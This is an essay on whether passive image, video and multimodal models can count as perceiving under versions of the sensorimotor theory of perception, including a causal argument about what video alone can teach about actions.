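# Do passive image, video and multimodal models perceive? The sensorimotor account applied to machine vision

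## What the sensorimotor account claims, and what makes a model passive

According to the sensorimotor account, a theory in psychology and the philosophy of mind, to perceive is to explore the world with a practical grasp of how stimulation changes as one moves. A person looking at a cup moves her eyes and head, and she is ready for how the cup's image will shift as she does. Most image and video models make no such movements. They learn from photographs and recordings that people made, and they cannot turn a camera. If the account is right, such models may not perceive at all, even if they are good at naming what a picture contains.

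O'Regan and Noë (2001) gave the theory its best-known form in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They proposed that seeing is an activity, and that the brain need not store the scene in detail because the scene is still there and an eye movement will bring back any part of it. They rejected the idea that people see because the brain builds an inner picture of the scene. Even a perfect inner picture, they argued, would leave seeing unexplained, since there is nobody inside the head to look at it.

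### Laws that link movement and stimulation

A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between a perceiver's movement and the resulting change in its sensory stimulation. In *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, Pak (2025) gives the example of a sponge, whose softness a person feels only by squeezing it. Anyone who knew the exact pressure and area of contact could quantify the relation. In the simplest version, the contingency is written *s′* = *As*, where *s* is a list of numbers describing the current stimulation, *A* is a matrix describing an action, and *s′* is the stimulation after the action. Pak notes that this is a simplification, because real senses and muscles are not linear and the equation assumes that only the agent's own actions change what it senses.

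O'Regan and Noë use a story about a remote-controlled vessel at the wreck of the Titanic to explain why a brain would need such laws. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the engineers no longer know which dial belongs to which sensor or which lever moves what. They can work it out by pressing levers and watching what changes. According to O'Regan and Noë, the brain is in a similar position. Nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear, but the two kinds of signal change differently when the body moves.

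O'Regan and Noë divide the contingencies of vision into two classes. Apparatus-related contingencies depend on the sense organ. When the eye turns, the image on the retina shifts and distorts, whatever the person is looking at. Object-related contingencies depend on the thing seen. A round coin, for instance, projects an ellipse when it tilts. This astonished one patient who gained sight after being blind from birth. O'Regan and Noë take the coin's visual shape to be the whole set of distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved, and they hold that the brain codes the shape by extracting laws from that set. They concede that the division is somewhat artificial. For example, an object hides its far side both because the eye has a single viewpoint and because the object has sides.

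Some of these laws hold whatever code the brain uses. If the eye moves along a straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, so the pattern in the brain stays the same. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled. A machine with a very different internal code could therefore learn the same law, provided it could move its eye or find out in some other way what the movement would do.

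### What seeing requires

According to O'Regan and Noë, to see, an animal must explore its surroundings in a way governed by both classes of contingency. It must also be "tuned to" those contingencies, meaning it actively exercises its mastery of them.

O'Regan and Noë's main illustration is a missile guidance system that uses a camera to follow an enemy aircraft. If the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts to the right, and if the missile slows down, the image shrinks by a predictable amount. When the system adapts to these changes and stays on the target, they are willing to say that it has mastery of the contingencies of tracking aircraft. If the system breaks down, the camera may still sample the scene and the signal may still arrive, but the system no longer makes proper use of the signal and loses that mastery. They add that even the broken system has "a kind of ineffectual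 mastery" of its contingencies. Mastery also depends on what the system is for. In a fairground ride, the same hardware ought to lurch and lunge to frighten people, so different behaviour would count as mastery.

So an artefact can have mastery, and this account gives no grounds for dismissing image models merely because they are not alive. The missile in the example has mastery however it got its program, even if engineers wrote every line. But on O'Regan and Noë's terms, a model built to label photographs does not have mastery just because it labels them well. Its purpose determines which behaviour counts as mastery, but it must still master laws linking movement to stimulation, and labelling a photograph involves no movement.

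Mastery has to be practical. People cannot list the ways a convex surface's appearance changes as their eyes move over it, yet they notice when the laws change, for instance when new glasses make things distort whenever they turn their heads. The philosopher Ned Block objected that someone could program the few contingencies available to a paralysed and nearly blind person into a laptop, which clearly would not see. O'Regan and Noë replied that the laptop would lack the relevant kind of knowledge, by which they mean familiarity with the effects of bodily movement, because it has no body to move.

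The perceiver must also be exercising this mastery now. A missile may store programs for following many kinds of aircraft, but it uses one of them to follow the plane ahead. A person likewise knows how the appearance of countless objects changes with movement, and sees the object whose contingencies she is currently exercising her mastery of. This can continue through gaps in the input. A missile whose target has slipped out of view is still tracking it if the right turn would bring the target back into view.

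It is less clear how much actual movement the account requires. The article makes exploration a condition of vision. But in a reply to critics published with it, O'Regan and Noë wrote that experience requires knowledge of how movement would change stimulation, not action itself. They say a paralysed person can see, provided she once had some control over her visual input. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and later versions of the theory address the question in different ways.

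For visual awareness, O'Regan and Noë also require that a perceiver use its exercise of mastery in thinking, planning or talking. A driver deep in conversation steers by the car ahead without noticing that it is red. She exercises mastery, as an automatic pilot does, but she becomes aware of the colour only when she uses it in one of these ways. They apply this condition to "a creature (or a machine for that matter)" and treat awareness as a matter of degree, so that a machine is aware to the extent that it can plan and behave rationally. They rated the machines of 2001 low, and said they would rate a chess program higher if it could lose on purpose to avoid upsetting a child. Present-day language models plan and reason far better than any machine O'Regan and Noë were considering, but a model with no mastery to exercise cannot meet the condition, however well it plans.

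### What action contributes

Nobody disputes that movement affects what we perceive, since turning round changes what we see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) calls this dependence instrumental, because movement is only a means of getting a different input. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) compares the instrumental view to carrying a camera around. The carrying determines which picture the photographer gets but is not part of the picture. Noë himself holds that knowledge of how movement affects sensory stimulation constitutes the ability to perceive.

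*Can social interaction constitute social cognition?* (de Jaegher, di Paolo and Gallagher, 2010) makes a finer division, between three roles that social interaction might play in understanding other people. The same division can be applied to action in perception. Action is contextual if it alters perception without determining whether perception occurs, enabling if it is causally necessary for perception, and constitutive if it is part of what perception is. O'Regan and Noë compare seeing to dancing with a partner. In that example, the ballroom lighting is contextual, the dancers' past lessons are enabling, and the steps are constitutive. Herschbach, in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, criticises the scheme as unclear, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, a skill that a perceiver could have gained only by moving seems to be both an effect of past movement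 and a part of present seeing.

The scheme is still useful, because each role has a different implication for a model that cannot act. If action is contextual, the model may perceive, though perhaps less well. If action is constitutive, the model cannot perceive, however many recordings it is trained on. If action is enabling, the model may or may not perceive, since recordings might give a machine what an animal gets only by moving. Experiments in which animals fail to develop normal vision unless they move themselves can therefore show that action is enabling in those animals, but it would take further argument to show that action is constitutive of perception in them or in anything else.

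### Reafference and exafference

Reafference is stimulation caused by one's own movement, and exafference is stimulation caused by anything else. The terms go back to Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstädt, who proposed in 1950 that the nervous system separates the two by keeping a copy of each command it sends to the muscles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an eye turning 10 degrees to the right. The copy of the command is +10 and the image shifts by −10. The sum is zero, so the viewer perceives no movement in the world. If an object in view had also moved 3 degrees to the right, its image would have shifted by only −7, and the sum of +3 would be exafference.

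The theory that people see a stable world by subtracting the effects of their own eye movements has run into trouble. Observers fail to notice shifts of the whole scene up to 30% as large as the eye movement, which suggests that any subtraction is very rough. O'Regan and Noë think no such correction is needed, because to see an object as stationary is to know how its image would shift if the eye moved. But the distinction between stimulation caused by one's own movement (reafferent) and stimulation caused by the world does not depend on the mechanism. Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, argue that much early animal sensing was reafferent, since an animal that moves its whole body will almost inevitably affect its own senses.

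For a model that learns from video, all stimulation is exafference. When the camera pans, the image shifts just as it does for a turning eye, but the model issued no command. It may learn to separate camera motion from object motion, because a pan moves the whole background together, but the camera motion is still somebody else's. In 2001, O'Regan and Noë imagined a neural network with an eye-like sensor and a muscle-like device to move it. They predicted that the network would learn apparatus-related laws first, and that it would also acquire a notion of "self", because it could tell what it systematically controls from what it does not.

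### How the basic kinds of model learn and run

These models are neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from a target and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. When people later run the model, the weights normally stay fixed.

An **image classifier** learns from photographs with labels such as "spaniel". Given one image, it outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list, and training raises the probability of the correct label. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, stress that people both gather and label the training data. Brette, in *The machine learning analogy of perception*, adds that training treats the pictures as independent, whereas a perceiver's input flows continuously and changes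 according to laws. Training programs often crop or flip the pictures at random, which looks a little like a change of viewpoint, but the classifier does not make the change and typically receives no record of which one was made.

An **image-text model** learns from pictures with captions, mostly from the web. In the common design, one network turns each picture into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for each caption. Training on a batch of *N* picture-caption pairs makes the two lists more similar for the *N* matching pairs and less similar for the *N*² − *N* mismatched combinations. Once trained, the model scores how well a picture fits any caption a person supplies.

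A **video predictor** receives part of a recording and predicts the rest, either as pixels or as a compressed code. It needs no labels because the recording contains the answer. People use it to forecast what happens next in a clip, or use its internal code for other tasks.

A **video generator** learns from clips with text descriptions. Most current designs add random noise to a clip and train the network to remove it. To make a new video, the system starts with pure noise and a written prompt, then removes the noise in steps. Other designs produce a video piece by piece, using each piece as input for the next.

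A **multimodal language model** converts an image into a series of codes and places them alongside the codes for words. It learns to predict the next word in documents that mix text and pictures. Developers then train it on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. When a person gives it an image and a question, it writes a reply word by word.

### Three ways of being passive

People who call these models "passive" may mean any of three things. A model is passive in training if it learns from data whose collection it did not control. It lacks an action variable if nothing in its input or output represents a movement of the sensor or the body. It is passive in use if it cannot affect its next input when it runs.

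| Model | Source of training data | Action variable | Control over input in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Other people's labelled photographs | None | None |
| Image-text model | Other people's captioned pictures | None | None |
| Video predictor | Other people's recordings | None in the basic form | None |
| Video generator | Other people's recordings, with descriptions | None in the basic form, though a prompt may ask for a camera move | None over any sensor; some designs reuse their own output |
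| Multimodal language model | Other people's pictures and text, then ratings of its own answers | None for movement in the basic form | None over a fixed image |

In their basic forms, all five are passive in all three senses. A video generator that builds on its own earlier frames does change its next input, but it uses no sensor and nothing in the world can correct the result, so this is closer to imagining than to looking. A multimodal language model has some influence over its input because it can request a better photograph from its user. Many such models can now also use tools to crop an image or control a computer, and with these tools they are no longer passive in use.

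Other systems can be passive in one of the three senses but not in another. A network that learns from recordings of human drivers, with the steering angle stored beside each frame, is passive in training but has an action variable. If it then steers a real car, it is also active in use. A network that learned by moving a robot's camera but now receives only stored photographs was active in training and is passive in use. The missile has an action variable and controls its input, but it may never have learned anything.

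*A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes the sensory changes that movements would produce if sensing did not affect movement (open loop) from the paths a system follows when sensing and movement affect each other (closed loop). This distinction explains why an action variable is not enough for control. A model with an action variable can represent the open-loop relation without acting, but only a system that controls its input can follow a closed-loop path. O'Regan and Noë seem to require such a path when they say that a perceiver must be currently exercising its mastery of sensorimotor contingencies.

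### The question

The sensorimotor account distinguishes perceiving from accurate recognition. People can pick out a target picture from a series shown at one picture every 125 milliseconds, too fast for an eye movement, and an image classifier does something similar. O'Regan and Noë answer that viewers may be relying on a few distinctive features of familiar things, and are probably not seeing the pictures in the normal sense. They cite an experiment with unfamiliar symbols resembling Chinese characters, which vanished as soon as the viewer's eyes moved. Viewers needed hundreds of trials to tell three symbols apart, and often failed again when a symbol appeared as little as half a degree from the learnt position. The result is good evidence that eye movements help people learn new shapes, but weaker evidence that a viewer who recognises a flashed picture has not seen it. A critic may fairly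 say that the second conclusion depends largely on how the account defines perceiving.

Perceiving in this sense also differs from conscious experience, although O'Regan and Noë would resist a sharp separation. They hold that mastery of these laws, once a creature uses it in thought and planning, accounts for what it is like to see. A reader can accept their conditions on perceiving and reject that further claim, and few people would say the missile has experiences. The question about any given model is therefore whether it explores something through changes it can bring about itself, under laws of both classes, and exercises a practical mastery of those laws as it does so.

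## How the versions of the account judge a model that only receives data

Supporters of the sensorimotor account agree that perceiving depends on laws that link movement to stimulation. They disagree about how a perceiver must grasp those laws, whether it must be using them at the time, and whether it must be alive. A model could therefore meet the conditions of one version but not another. It is least likely to meet them if it is passive both in training and in use. Supporters have written mainly about animals, people, missiles and robots, so for most versions we must infer the verdict on such a model from the stated conditions.

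### Skill without life

In *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) say that a system has a sensing capacity if it has mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies that currently hold for it. The missile in the 2001 article has such a capacity. A perceptual capacity is a sensing capacity that belongs to a perceiver. Perceivers can use their sensing in more situations than missiles can, and express it in more kinds of behaviour, such as pointing at a coloured object or naming its colour. Degenaar and O'Regan concede that it may be impossible to draw a precise line between perceivers and other systems.

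This definition implies, though they do not discuss the case, that a passive model does not even sense. None of its actions changes its stimulation, so it has no contingencies to master. It ranks below the missile even though, unlike the missile, it can name colours. When a person names a colour, the word expresses her capacity to sense, which the model lacks.

Passive training, by contrast, does not count against a model on this version. Degenaar and O'Regan hold that whether something has experiences now does not depend on its past. They cite the philosopher Donald Davidson's "swampman", an exact copy of a person that comes into existence by accident. It has no history, but it could deal with its surroundings as well as the original, and they see no reason to call its experiences less real. They apply the same reasoning to robots, whether engineers designed their skills or the robots developed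 them. So a network that learned only from other people's recordings could start to perceive once someone gave it a camera to move, provided it moved the camera skilfully and had a wide enough range of other abilities.

Past action still matters as a cause. Someone who never moved her eyes, they write, would presumably have no opportunity to become attuned to the effects of eye movements. Of the three roles, past action therefore has the enabling one, while present skill is constitutive. Experiments would then have to settle whether recordings can stand in for past action.

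### Understanding and the inert perceiver

Noë puts more weight on what the perceiver understands. To perceive, a creature must implicitly grasp the contingencies and use that grasp. He calls the lack of this grasp despite good stimulation "experiential blindness". His main example is a man who wore prism spectacles in an experiment by the psychologist Ivo Kohler. Whenever the man moved his head, walls seemed to slant, roads to arch and trucks to bend. The light reaching his eyes was sharp and carried full information, so Noë attributes the trouble to a failure of understanding.

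Noë admits that this blindness was partial, since the man still recognised trucks and trees. This matters for machine vision because image models are good at recognising such objects. The case supports the claim that seeing where things are depends on expectations about movement, but it gives much less support to the claim that recognising things also depends on them.

Noë comes closest to describing a passive model in a thought experiment about touch. He imagines a person who is deaf and blind, cannot move, and has no sense of her body's position, but whose skin has normal sensation. Someone presses a warm spoon against her thigh. Noë thinks she would feel warmth but could not tell where on her body it was, and at best could guess that something outside her had caused it. She also could not perceive that an object was rectangular, because no single sensation corresponds to a rectangle. People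 feel the shape by understanding how their sensations would change as their hands moved over it.

Noë says that a truly inert creature would lack the knowledge needed to perceive. Extending this claim to a passive model is an inference that holds only if the model lacks that knowledge too. Noë suggests that an animal can test and learn the relevant patterns only by moving itself, but he offers this to explain an experiment on kittens and does not rule out that something else could learn them another way.

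Being able to perceive also differs from perceiving. Noë's book says that sensorimotor knowledge constitutes the *ability* to perceive, which a sleeping person keeps. His later paper *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* defines perceiving itself as exploring the environment while using that knowledge. By this definition, a passive model that somehow had the knowledge would still not be perceiving, because it explores nothing.

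### Four meanings of "sensorimotor contingency"

Buhrmann and colleagues argue that part of the confusion comes from the term "sensorimotor contingency", which covers four different things. They describe an agent and its surroundings with five variables: the state of the environment *e*, the position of the body *p*, the state of the sensors *s*, the agent's internal state *a* and the motor command *m*. Sensor input depends on the environment and the body's position. The sensors affect the internal state, the internal state drives the motor command according to the equation *ṁ* = *M*(*a*), and the command moves the body, which changes the sensor input.

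The **sensorimotor environment** is the relation *f*(*s*, *m*) = 0 that remains when a researcher removes the equation *ṁ* = *M*(*a*) and lets the motor state *m* vary freely. This relation can sometimes be written as *s* = *g*(*m*). Its local slope is the partial derivative ∂*s*/∂*m*, the change in the sensors for a small change in the motor state while everything else stays fixed.

A camera that pans across a room gives a simple case. Let *m* be the angle of the camera, *φ* the direction of a lamp, and *F* the focal length of the lens measured in pixels. If the camera turns about the centre of its lens, the lamp's image lies at a distance *s* = *F* tan(*φ* − *m*) from the middle of the picture, so

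∂*s*/∂*m* = −(*F* + *s*²/*F*).

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, turning it one degree to the right moves a lamp in the middle of the picture about 17 pixels to the left. A lamp 45 degrees to the side moves about 35 pixels. The lamps move by the same amounts whether a person, a timer or a gust of wind turns the camera.

The other three notions depend on how the agent behaves. The definitions in the table come from Buhrmann and colleagues, and the camera example is new.

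| Notion | Definition | The panning camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | The relation *f*(*s*, *m*) = 0, with *m* free to vary | The shift of the picture for every possible turn |
| Sensorimotor habitat | All the paths of *s* and *m* that the closed loop produces over a range of starting conditions; locally, the total derivative d*s*/d*m*, with *m* now governed by *a* | None if a timer drives the motor. If the camera turns towards whatever moves, the habitat includes its typical lags, overshoots and stops |
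| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern within the habitat that contributes to a task | Keeping a walking person in the middle of the picture, if the task is to follow people |
| Sensorimotor strategy | An organisation of coordinations that the agent regularly uses because it has proved better by some norm | Waiting at the doorway instead of chasing, because the camera then loses fewer people |

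Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to the walls of a room, which limit what a person can do inside but do not determine whether she meditates or exercises. Their distinctions also remove the odd idea that a broken missile has "ineffectual mastery". The missile may still fly in stable patterns, but these are not coordinations because they do not help it track aircraft.

A simulation by Buhrmann and colleagues shows why it is not enough to know the sensorimotor environment. They used artificial evolution to produce a small neural network that moved along a line with a single distance sensor and had to approach narrow bumps and leave wide ones. The bumps varied in height and position, so no single reading could tell the two kinds apart. The best network moved back and forth over the edge of a bump, which carried it towards the peak of a narrow bump and away from a wide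 one. A complete map of how the sensor reading changed with position and speed did not explain how the network told the bumps apart, so the researchers had to look at the loop between sensing and moving. The simulation is very simple, but it shows the difference between knowing what each movement would do and having the skill to use movement to find something out.

A passive model that learns from the camera's footage has no habitat, coordinations or strategies, because nothing it does changes what it receives. Even the sensorimotor environment is only half present in its data, since the footage normally contains the pictures (*s*) without the commands (*m*). The footage does contain traces of the habitat of whoever filmed it. A person filming a party turns towards laughter and lingers on faces, and a model can learn that videos tend to show these movements, but the skill of looking belongs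 to that person.

### Norms, autonomy and life

Buhrmann and colleagues leave open where the norms behind a strategy come from. In their later book, *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), they trace these norms to the agent's autonomy, according to Netland's *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* (2022). An autonomous system here is a network of processes that sustain one another, each of which would eventually stop without the others. The system is also adaptive if it can detect that it is heading towards breakdown and adjust in time to prevent it.

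A living cell is the standard example, but a set of habits can also form such a network. Lighting a cigarette doesn't help a smoker survive, but it requires her to act in the right order, and doing so helps to maintain her as a smoker. On this view, things are meaningful to a perceiver because they are relevant to what it is maintaining.

A passive model fails these conditions in two ways, although this verdict too is an inference. Its outputs do not affect what it receives next, and it does not maintain anything. Its weights stay the same on a disk whether or not anyone runs it. Developers may delete a model that performs badly, so its outputs can affect whether it survives, but the developers are then doing the regulating, because the model does not detect the threat and change its behaviour in response.

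Degenaar and O'Regan reject the idea that perceivers must be alive, and with it the claim that conscious perception consists partly in autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces itself. They imagine a living thing that has a metabolism but only the sensing skills of a missile. They also imagine a machine that walks, talks, responds to people's emotions and writes papers about its own consciousness, but runs on batteries and eventually wears out because it cannot renew itself. They say their opponents would have to grant conscious perception to the living thing and deny it to the machine. They think this is backwards, because people learn to apply the concept of perceptual experience without knowing anything about metabolism.

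Netland answers that this misdescribes the opposing view, which requires adaptive autonomy and leaves open whether something without a metabolism could have it. He also argues that sensorimotor skill cannot explain why things matter to a perceiver. Degenaar and O'Regan had suggested that the emotional side of perceiving a sad friend may lie partly in an inclination to comfort her. Netland objects that the inclination itself needs explaining, because something in how the friend looks must move the perceiver to comfort her. He has found a real gap, since Degenaar and O'Regan themselves say that appealing to such inclinations goes well beyond the core of their theory.

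Netland's argument about machines is less convincing. He points out that every case of perception so far has occurred in a living organism, and concludes that speaking of perception without autonomy detaches the word from the cases that give it meaning. But those organisms also had metabolisms, which he agrees may not be necessary. He adds that building a machine to imitate a perceiver does not make it one, because nothing is at stake for it. Yet he accepts that if an artificial system consistently behaved like a perceiver over a long time, we would need very good reasons to deny that it perceived, and he says it would then also meet the behavioural criteria for adaptive autonomy. This narrows the dispute considerably, because both sides would judge the battery-powered machine by the same behaviour and might well reach the same verdict.

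The dispute makes no difference for a passive model, because it has neither the skills that Degenaar and O'Regan require nor the autonomy that Netland requires. Whether perception requires life matters more for robots and other systems that act. Taraborelli and Mossio (2008) point out in *On the relation between the enactive and the sensorimotor approach to perception* that sensorimotor theories allow for artificial perceivers in principle, whereas the original enactive view requires a living system or one with all the relevant properties of living things.

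### Activity without stored knowledge

Radical enactivists think that O'Regan and Noë's 2001 account relies too much on knowledge. Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, notes that hardly anyone knows how a cup's image would move across their retina if their eyes turned, either as a fact they could state or as a skill they could demonstrate. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity without having mastered it, and a person breathes without knowing how. Hutto therefore proposes to delete skill and mastery from the definition, leaving seeing as an activity by which one explores the world.

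In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) extend this approach to basic minds in general, which they say do not work by manipulating contents. Myin and Hutto apply it to colour in *Enacting is Enough*. They hold that a person sees a colour because she is exercising certain abilities, that merely having the abilities is not enough, and that knowledge about them adds nothing.

Myin, Zahidi and Degenaar argue in *Perceptual presence enacted* that an organism can be attuned to a tree without representing it, much as the planets follow Newton's laws without containing a model of them. They suggest that the fit between perceiver and world may consist only in their interaction unfolding as it did in the organism's past.

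The radical enactivist version is probably the least favourable to a passive model. Everything such a model has learned lies in its weights, and radical enactivists identify perceiving with activity, which no inner store can replace. Training does not supply that activity, even though training images act on the model and Myin and Hutto count being acted upon as part of acting in a broad sense. Myin and Hutto are describing interactions between creatures and the world, and a training set does not interact with the model, because the next photograph is the same whatever the model outputs for the last one.

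The appeal to the past is also hard to reconcile with the swampman, although Degenaar is an author of both papers. A network trained on recordings would not perceive when it first received a movable camera if a history of interaction is necessary, but it might perceive at once if only present skill counts. The remark about the past is part of an explanation of why ordinary perception feels more real than synaesthesia (in which, for example, a letter may seem coloured), so it may not be meant as a strict condition. Noë (2021) makes a different complaint in *The enactive approach*, that Hutto and Myin sidestep the problem of how the world comes to be present to a perceiver at all.

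### Gibson's alternative

James Gibson's ecological psychology also treats perceiving as something active animals do, and O'Regan and Noë say they differ from him mainly in purpose. Mossio and Taraborelli (2008), in *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*, argue that the difference is more fundamental. Both theories hold that perceivers pick up invariants, patterns that stay the same while other things change, but they disagree about what the patterns are made of.

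Mossio and Taraborelli's first example is the cross ratio. For four points A, B, C and D along a straight edge, it is (AD × BC)/(AC × BD). If the points lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cross ratio is (3 × 1)/(2 × 2) = 0.75. When the edge is seen at a slant, the images of the points might lie at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. All the distances have changed, but the cross ratio is still 0.75. A ratio that stays constant while the view changes is therefore information that the edge is rigid. This holds whether the viewer walks past the edge, someone carries her past it, or the edge itself turns.

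For the sensorimotor theorist, an invariant is a property of movement and stimulation together. Mossio and Taraborelli cite a formula by David Philipona and colleagues, *φ*(*M*, *E*) = *φ*<sub>b</sub>(*φ*<sub>a</sub>(*M*), *E*). The motor command *M* determines the body's position through *φ*<sub>a</sub>, and that position and the environment *E* together determine the stimulation through *φ*<sub>b</sub>. Without *M*, there is no such law to learn. Mossio and Taraborelli conclude that ecological invariants are specific to a transformation of the stimulus, while sensorimotor invariants are specific to a movement.

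Video contains Gibson's invariants, so a model that learns from it could in principle extract the cross ratio or motion parallax (the way near things sweep across the view faster than far ones). People can do this without moving, since they see an object's depth and shape when only the object moves, and this is good evidence against the strong claim that all perceptual information involves the perceiver's own motor commands. Mossio and Taraborelli noted in 2008 that the ecological approach had four decades of experiments behind it, while the sensorimotor approach had not yet become an experimental programme.

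On Gibson's view, it is still unclear whether the model perceives. Ecological psychologists hold that animals pick up invariants in order to perceive affordances, the possibilities for action that their surroundings offer. A model that does nothing has no possibilities for action. So if Gibson is right, a passive model may extract the same information that perceivers use, but it is doubtful that this amounts to perceiving.

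### Whether unexercised expectations are enough

The reading most favourable to a passive model comes from O'Regan and Noë's remark that experience requires sensorimotor knowledge rather than action. Suppose a model receives one photograph of a kitchen and correctly predicts how the view would change if the camera moved left, forward or down. If such predictions are enough for perception, the model perceives the kitchen without moving anything.

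The best argument for this reading comes from paralysis. Noë says that paralysed people see because they keep their grasp of the contingencies. He adds that most of them can move their eyes, and that complete paralysis of the eyes would cause blindness, because an image held still on the retina fades. But he also says that this fading is probably a kind of sensory fatigue, like ceasing to feel a ring on one's finger. If so, it shows only that human receptors need changing input, and a camera's sensor does not have this kind of fatigue. If a person could not move at all, even her eyes, but a device shifted the image slightly to stop it from fading, it would be hard to deny that she could see.

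Hutto argues, on the other side, that experience cannot simply consist of expectations, because people whose expectations fail are surprised but go on having experiences. This works against the view that seeing requires every expectation to be right. It works less well if seeing is a matter of degree, since many of the expectations of the man in the prism spectacles failed at once and he did lose part of his normal sight. Hutto replies that if there is a grade of experience for every grade of skill, then skill has no special connection with experience. That does not follow, because if sight gets worse as skill gets worse, this is some evidence that the two are connected.

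The requirement that mastery be exercised now is a greater obstacle for the model. O'Regan and Noë's 2001 conditions include it, as do Noë's later definition and Myin and Hutto's account of colour. Mastery can be exercised without visible movement. Myin and Hutto say that enacting does not require constant bodily motion, and the 2001 missile can go on tracking a target that is briefly out of view. In such cases the system is ready to make a movement that would change its input. The paralysed person is also ready to look left, and would do so if her muscles recovered. The passive model has no way to change its input by moving, so its expectations about the kitchen can only lead to an output that somebody else reads.

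A defender could answer that this concerns the model's wiring, not its grasp of the kitchen. If someone attached a motor, the same expectations might guide the camera. The answer has some force, especially on Degenaar and O'Regan's version, where only present skill counts. But until someone attaches the motor, the model would still be at most a potential perceiver. The answer also assumes that the model's expectations are about the results of actions, although the model has only ever received a record of pictures changing.

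## Whether recorded change can teach what an action would do

A model trained on recordings can learn P(*o′* | *o*), the probability of each possible next frame *o′* given the current frame *o*. To steer a camera, it would also need to predict what comes next if the camera turns left or stays where it is. That requires P(*o′* | *o*, do(*a*)), where *a* is an action. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means that something sets the action to *a*, whatever would have happened otherwise.

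The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts video world models partly by this difference. Some only continue a recording, some take an action as input, and some exchange actions and observations with an environment as they run.

### Two worlds with the same recording

Suppose that in world A a motor pans the camera on a random half of all steps, and nothing else moves. In world B the camera never moves, but a backdrop on rollers slides sideways by the same distance on a random half of all steps.

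| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The camera | The scenery |
| Shift rate in the recording | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shift rate if someone holds the camera still | 0 | 0.5 |

The recorded rate is an average over whatever the camera happened to do:

P(shift) = P(pan) × P(shift | pan) + P(still) × P(shift | still).

In world A, the rate of shifts is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. In world B, the camera is always still, so the rate is P(shift | still) = 0.5. Both worlds have the same overall rate, though the terms that produce it differ, and a recording contains only the overall rate.

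More footage does not help a model tell the two worlds apart. If the steps are independent, any sequence of *n* steps has probability (1/2)ⁿ in both worlds, so a model that predicts as well as possible in world A does equally well in world B. Someone controlling the camera could tell the worlds apart in a few seconds by holding it still for ten steps. They would see no shifts in world A, and would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing none in world B. An animal with copies of its own motor commands would need no special test, because in world A the shifts would always accompany its commands to turn.

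Labels that record the camera's movements would distinguish these two worlds, but they are not always enough to show what an action would do. Suppose a camera operator pans only after hearing a train that has not yet entered the picture. In the labelled footage, a train follows nearly every pan, so a model could learn that panning makes trains appear. A system that controls the camera can discover that this is false by panning when no train is due.

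*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) states a general principle, standard in causal inference, that predicting recorded changes does not determine what would have happened under other actions without interventions or further assumptions. The argument about video is therefore largely about which assumptions are reasonable.

One possible assumption is that the recordings come from several agents who behave differently. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) starts with a film of a television whose channel keeps changing. A viewer cannot tell from the film whether the set is faulty or somebody off screen has the remote control. Schur proves that recordings of a single agent's behaviour are generally not enough to settle this, then shows that recordings of several agents can be. In world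 A, footage would shift as often as its operator panned, for example on 20% of steps for one operator and 80% for another. In world B, it would shift on 50% of steps for every operator.

The method requires that the choice of operator affect the next frame only through the operator's actions. Much web video fails this requirement. If one operator films a harbour and the other a library, for example, their footage will differ for reasons unrelated to panning. Shift rates of 20% and 80% also fit more than one explanation. Panning may always shift the picture, with the operators panning at different rates. Or each operator may always perform a single, different action, with one action shifting the picture four times as often as the other. Schur's method picks the explanation with the least extreme effects, which is sure to be correct only if the operators differ enough. With two possible actions,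 one operator would have to pan always and another never. Even then, the method doesn't name the actions it recovers, so someone needs a few labelled examples to identify them.

### What real video reveals about the camera

A defender of video models can reply that real footage often reveals how the camera moved, because near objects shift across the image more than distant ones (motion parallax) and the background moves together. A model trained on enough video could therefore infer the camera's path and predict how the view would change along a different one, which would answer a question about an intervention.

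This reply assumes that whole scenes seldom move together, which is nearly always true. But while video can teach a model how stimulation depends on the camera's position, it can't teach how that position depends on the model's own commands, because the footage contains no such commands.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on web video without any record of actions, so it learned its own short codes for the changes between frames. To steer the model with real commands, they had to train a small second network, which they call a controller, on robot recordings that included the commands. The controller turned each command into one of the model's codes. It also needed the preceding frames, because the same arm movement looks different from different camera positions. When it received the command alone, it settled on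 a code that produced no movement.

With the controller in place, the model could plan how to move a robot arm to a goal about as well as V-JEPA 2-AC, a comparable model trained with known actions, though less well than the best specialised model. In a navigation task it did worse than a model built for navigation but better than a system that chose its movements without a world model. So the model did lack this link, but the link seems fairly easy to add, because most of what the model needed to know about the results of movement came from other people's footage.

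### The traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) use a similar distinction in *LLMs don't know anything* to argue that prediction cannot amount to understanding. They describe coloured lights on a wall that appear in the order green, yellow, red, over and over. Anyone can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or knowing what would change it. They argue that no amount of prediction can give a system the idea of making something happen.

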